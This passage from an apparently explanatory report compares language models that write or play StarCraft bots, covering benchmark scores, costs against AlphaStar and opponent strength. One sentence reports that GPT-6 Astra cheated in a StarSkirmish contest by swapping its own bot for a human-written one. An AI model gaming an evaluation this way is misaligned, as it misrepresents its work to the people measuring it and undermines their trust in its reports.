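The models were less good at recognising their best work. In one session, GPT-6 Astra had written a version after about 12 minutes that won all 16 games when the researchers tested it later, but the version it submitted won 12. Some of that gap may be chance, since Huang and Xiao found that replaying a bot's games did not always give the same results.

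These bots are a serious alternative to reinforcement learning for beating the built-in AI. Liu's single-machine agent won 94% of its games at level 10 after learning a rush suited to one small map. GPT-6 Astra's best bot won all 16 of its games on maps it had not practised on, although the model's other two bots for that level were much less reliable.

### One hour to write a Brood War bot

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 15 October 2026) gives its bots harder opponents. Each model had one hour to write a Protoss bot for Brood War in C++. It started from a bot that only gathered minerals, and it had three demonstration bots and code libraries for analysing maps and simulating fights. It could also play practice games and read reports on them.

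Each of nine models wrote five bots. Every bot played 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents: the three demonstration bots and ten competitive bots written by people. All games were Protoss against Protoss on three maps. A model's score is the average win rate of its five bots.

GPT-6 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at just over a tenth of Astra's cost per bot. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came next, with scores between 37 and 39.

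The three demonstration bots inflate these scores. A bot that always beat them would score 23 even if it lost every other game. If it scored 38, it would win only about 19% of its games against the ten competitive bots.

GPT-6 Astra's bots won 7% of their games against the three strongest opponents, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, and no other model did better. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because people had far longer than an hour to develop their bots. But McPheeters points out that real bot tournaments are considerably harder than this test.

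The best predictor of a model's score was how often it practised against the seven strongest opponents. GPT-6 Astra started playing them early in the hour, while its bot was still losing. AlphaStar's league also concentrates training on hard opponents. But with only nine models, the correlation is weak evidence that this practice caused the higher scores. Better models may just choose their practice games more sensibly, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

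Rankings can depend on the set-up. Claude Opus 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Astra in the first version of *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026), published on 26 September. That version ran every model in the same software, while the newer version ran each model in its own developer's software. The first version also used less reasoning effort and scored the bots differently.

A score is also valid only if the model wrote the bot. Lane (2026) reported in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* that GPT-6 Astra replaced its own bot with a human-written one in a StarSkirmish contest in October 2026. The October benchmark gave the models no internet access.

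### Who pays for the training?

These systems look far cheaper than AlphaStar because most of their training took place before anyone applied them to StarCraft. The table lists the cost of preparing a player separately from the cost of running it.

| System | Preparation for StarCraft | Cost of playing |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, one race | $1.3–2.0 million for the league | One consumer GPU |
| EpicStar with GPT-4o mini | Five recorded wins | About 1–5 cents per game |
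| StarWM-Agent | Training StarWM on eight H100 GPUs | Up to three model calls per decision |
| JEV-Star | No model training | $3.71 per game |
| GPT-6 Astra, live in Brood War | No model training | $10.54–21.07 per game |
| Bots written by a model | One coding session per bot | No model fees |

The table leaves out the computation used to train the language models. Epoch AI's estimate of training computation for GPT-4 is 190 times its estimate for AlphaStar, and newer models probably took much more. A group choosing a method today can ignore this computation, because AI companies train these models for other reasons. But it would be wrong to conclude that competent StarCraft play requires little computation overall.

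The models also draw on human knowledge. Ma and colleagues asked Grandmaster-level players to judge four commercial models' answers to questions about StarCraft II, and the players rated GPT-4's answers best. Language models get this knowledge from text, while AlphaStar got its from replays. Written advice can supply a reasonable build order, but a replay also shows when to pull back a wounded soldier. This may be one reason why models that play live depend so much on scripts.

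JEV-Star's fees are small for a few matches. At $3.71 a game, it could play about 350,000 games before its fees reached the lower estimate of the cost of training AlphaStar's agents for one race. But league training would be impractical at that price, because each AlphaStar agent played the equivalent of nearly 60 million ten-minute games, which would cost more than $200 million.

When a language model writes bots, the bots can play any number of practice games on ordinary processors, and the model costs money only when it reads the results or changes the code. Writing bots is therefore a more plausible way for a language model to learn from large numbers of games than playing them itself.

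### Much weaker opponents than AlphaStar's

Wu and Hu roughly equate the built-in AI's level 5 with the middle of the human Silver league, level 7 with the bottom of Gold and level 10 with the bottom of Platinum. AlphaStar's final opponents were ladder players near its own rating, including professionals.

StarWM-Agent won half its games against the Elite AI, so the two would have about the same rating, more than 3,000 points below the final AlphaStar's. The game also had to pause during each of StarWM-Agent's decisions.

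The strength of GPT-6 Astra's best StarCraft II bot is harder to judge because it beat every level of the built-in AI, so those games set only a lower limit. They also don't reliably predict how it would do against people, as TStarBot1's losses to human players showed.

Cost is not a good reason to avoid human opponents. JEV-Star could play 90 games, as many as the final AlphaStar played on Battle.net, for about $330 in fees, and a finished bot could play them for almost nothing. A fair test would need to limit the bot's speed, since code can give orders far faster than a person.

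The Brood War systems cannot be compared with AlphaStar in this way, because AlphaStar never played that game. Their results rank them only against other Brood War programs, and the best human-written bots are still far ahead of anything a model has written in an hour.

A language model that writes bots may have one advantage in a long series against the same person: it could read the replays after each loss and rewrite its bot before the next game, whereas ROA-Star's network could not change between games. The tests described here did not measure how well that would work against a person who was also adapting.
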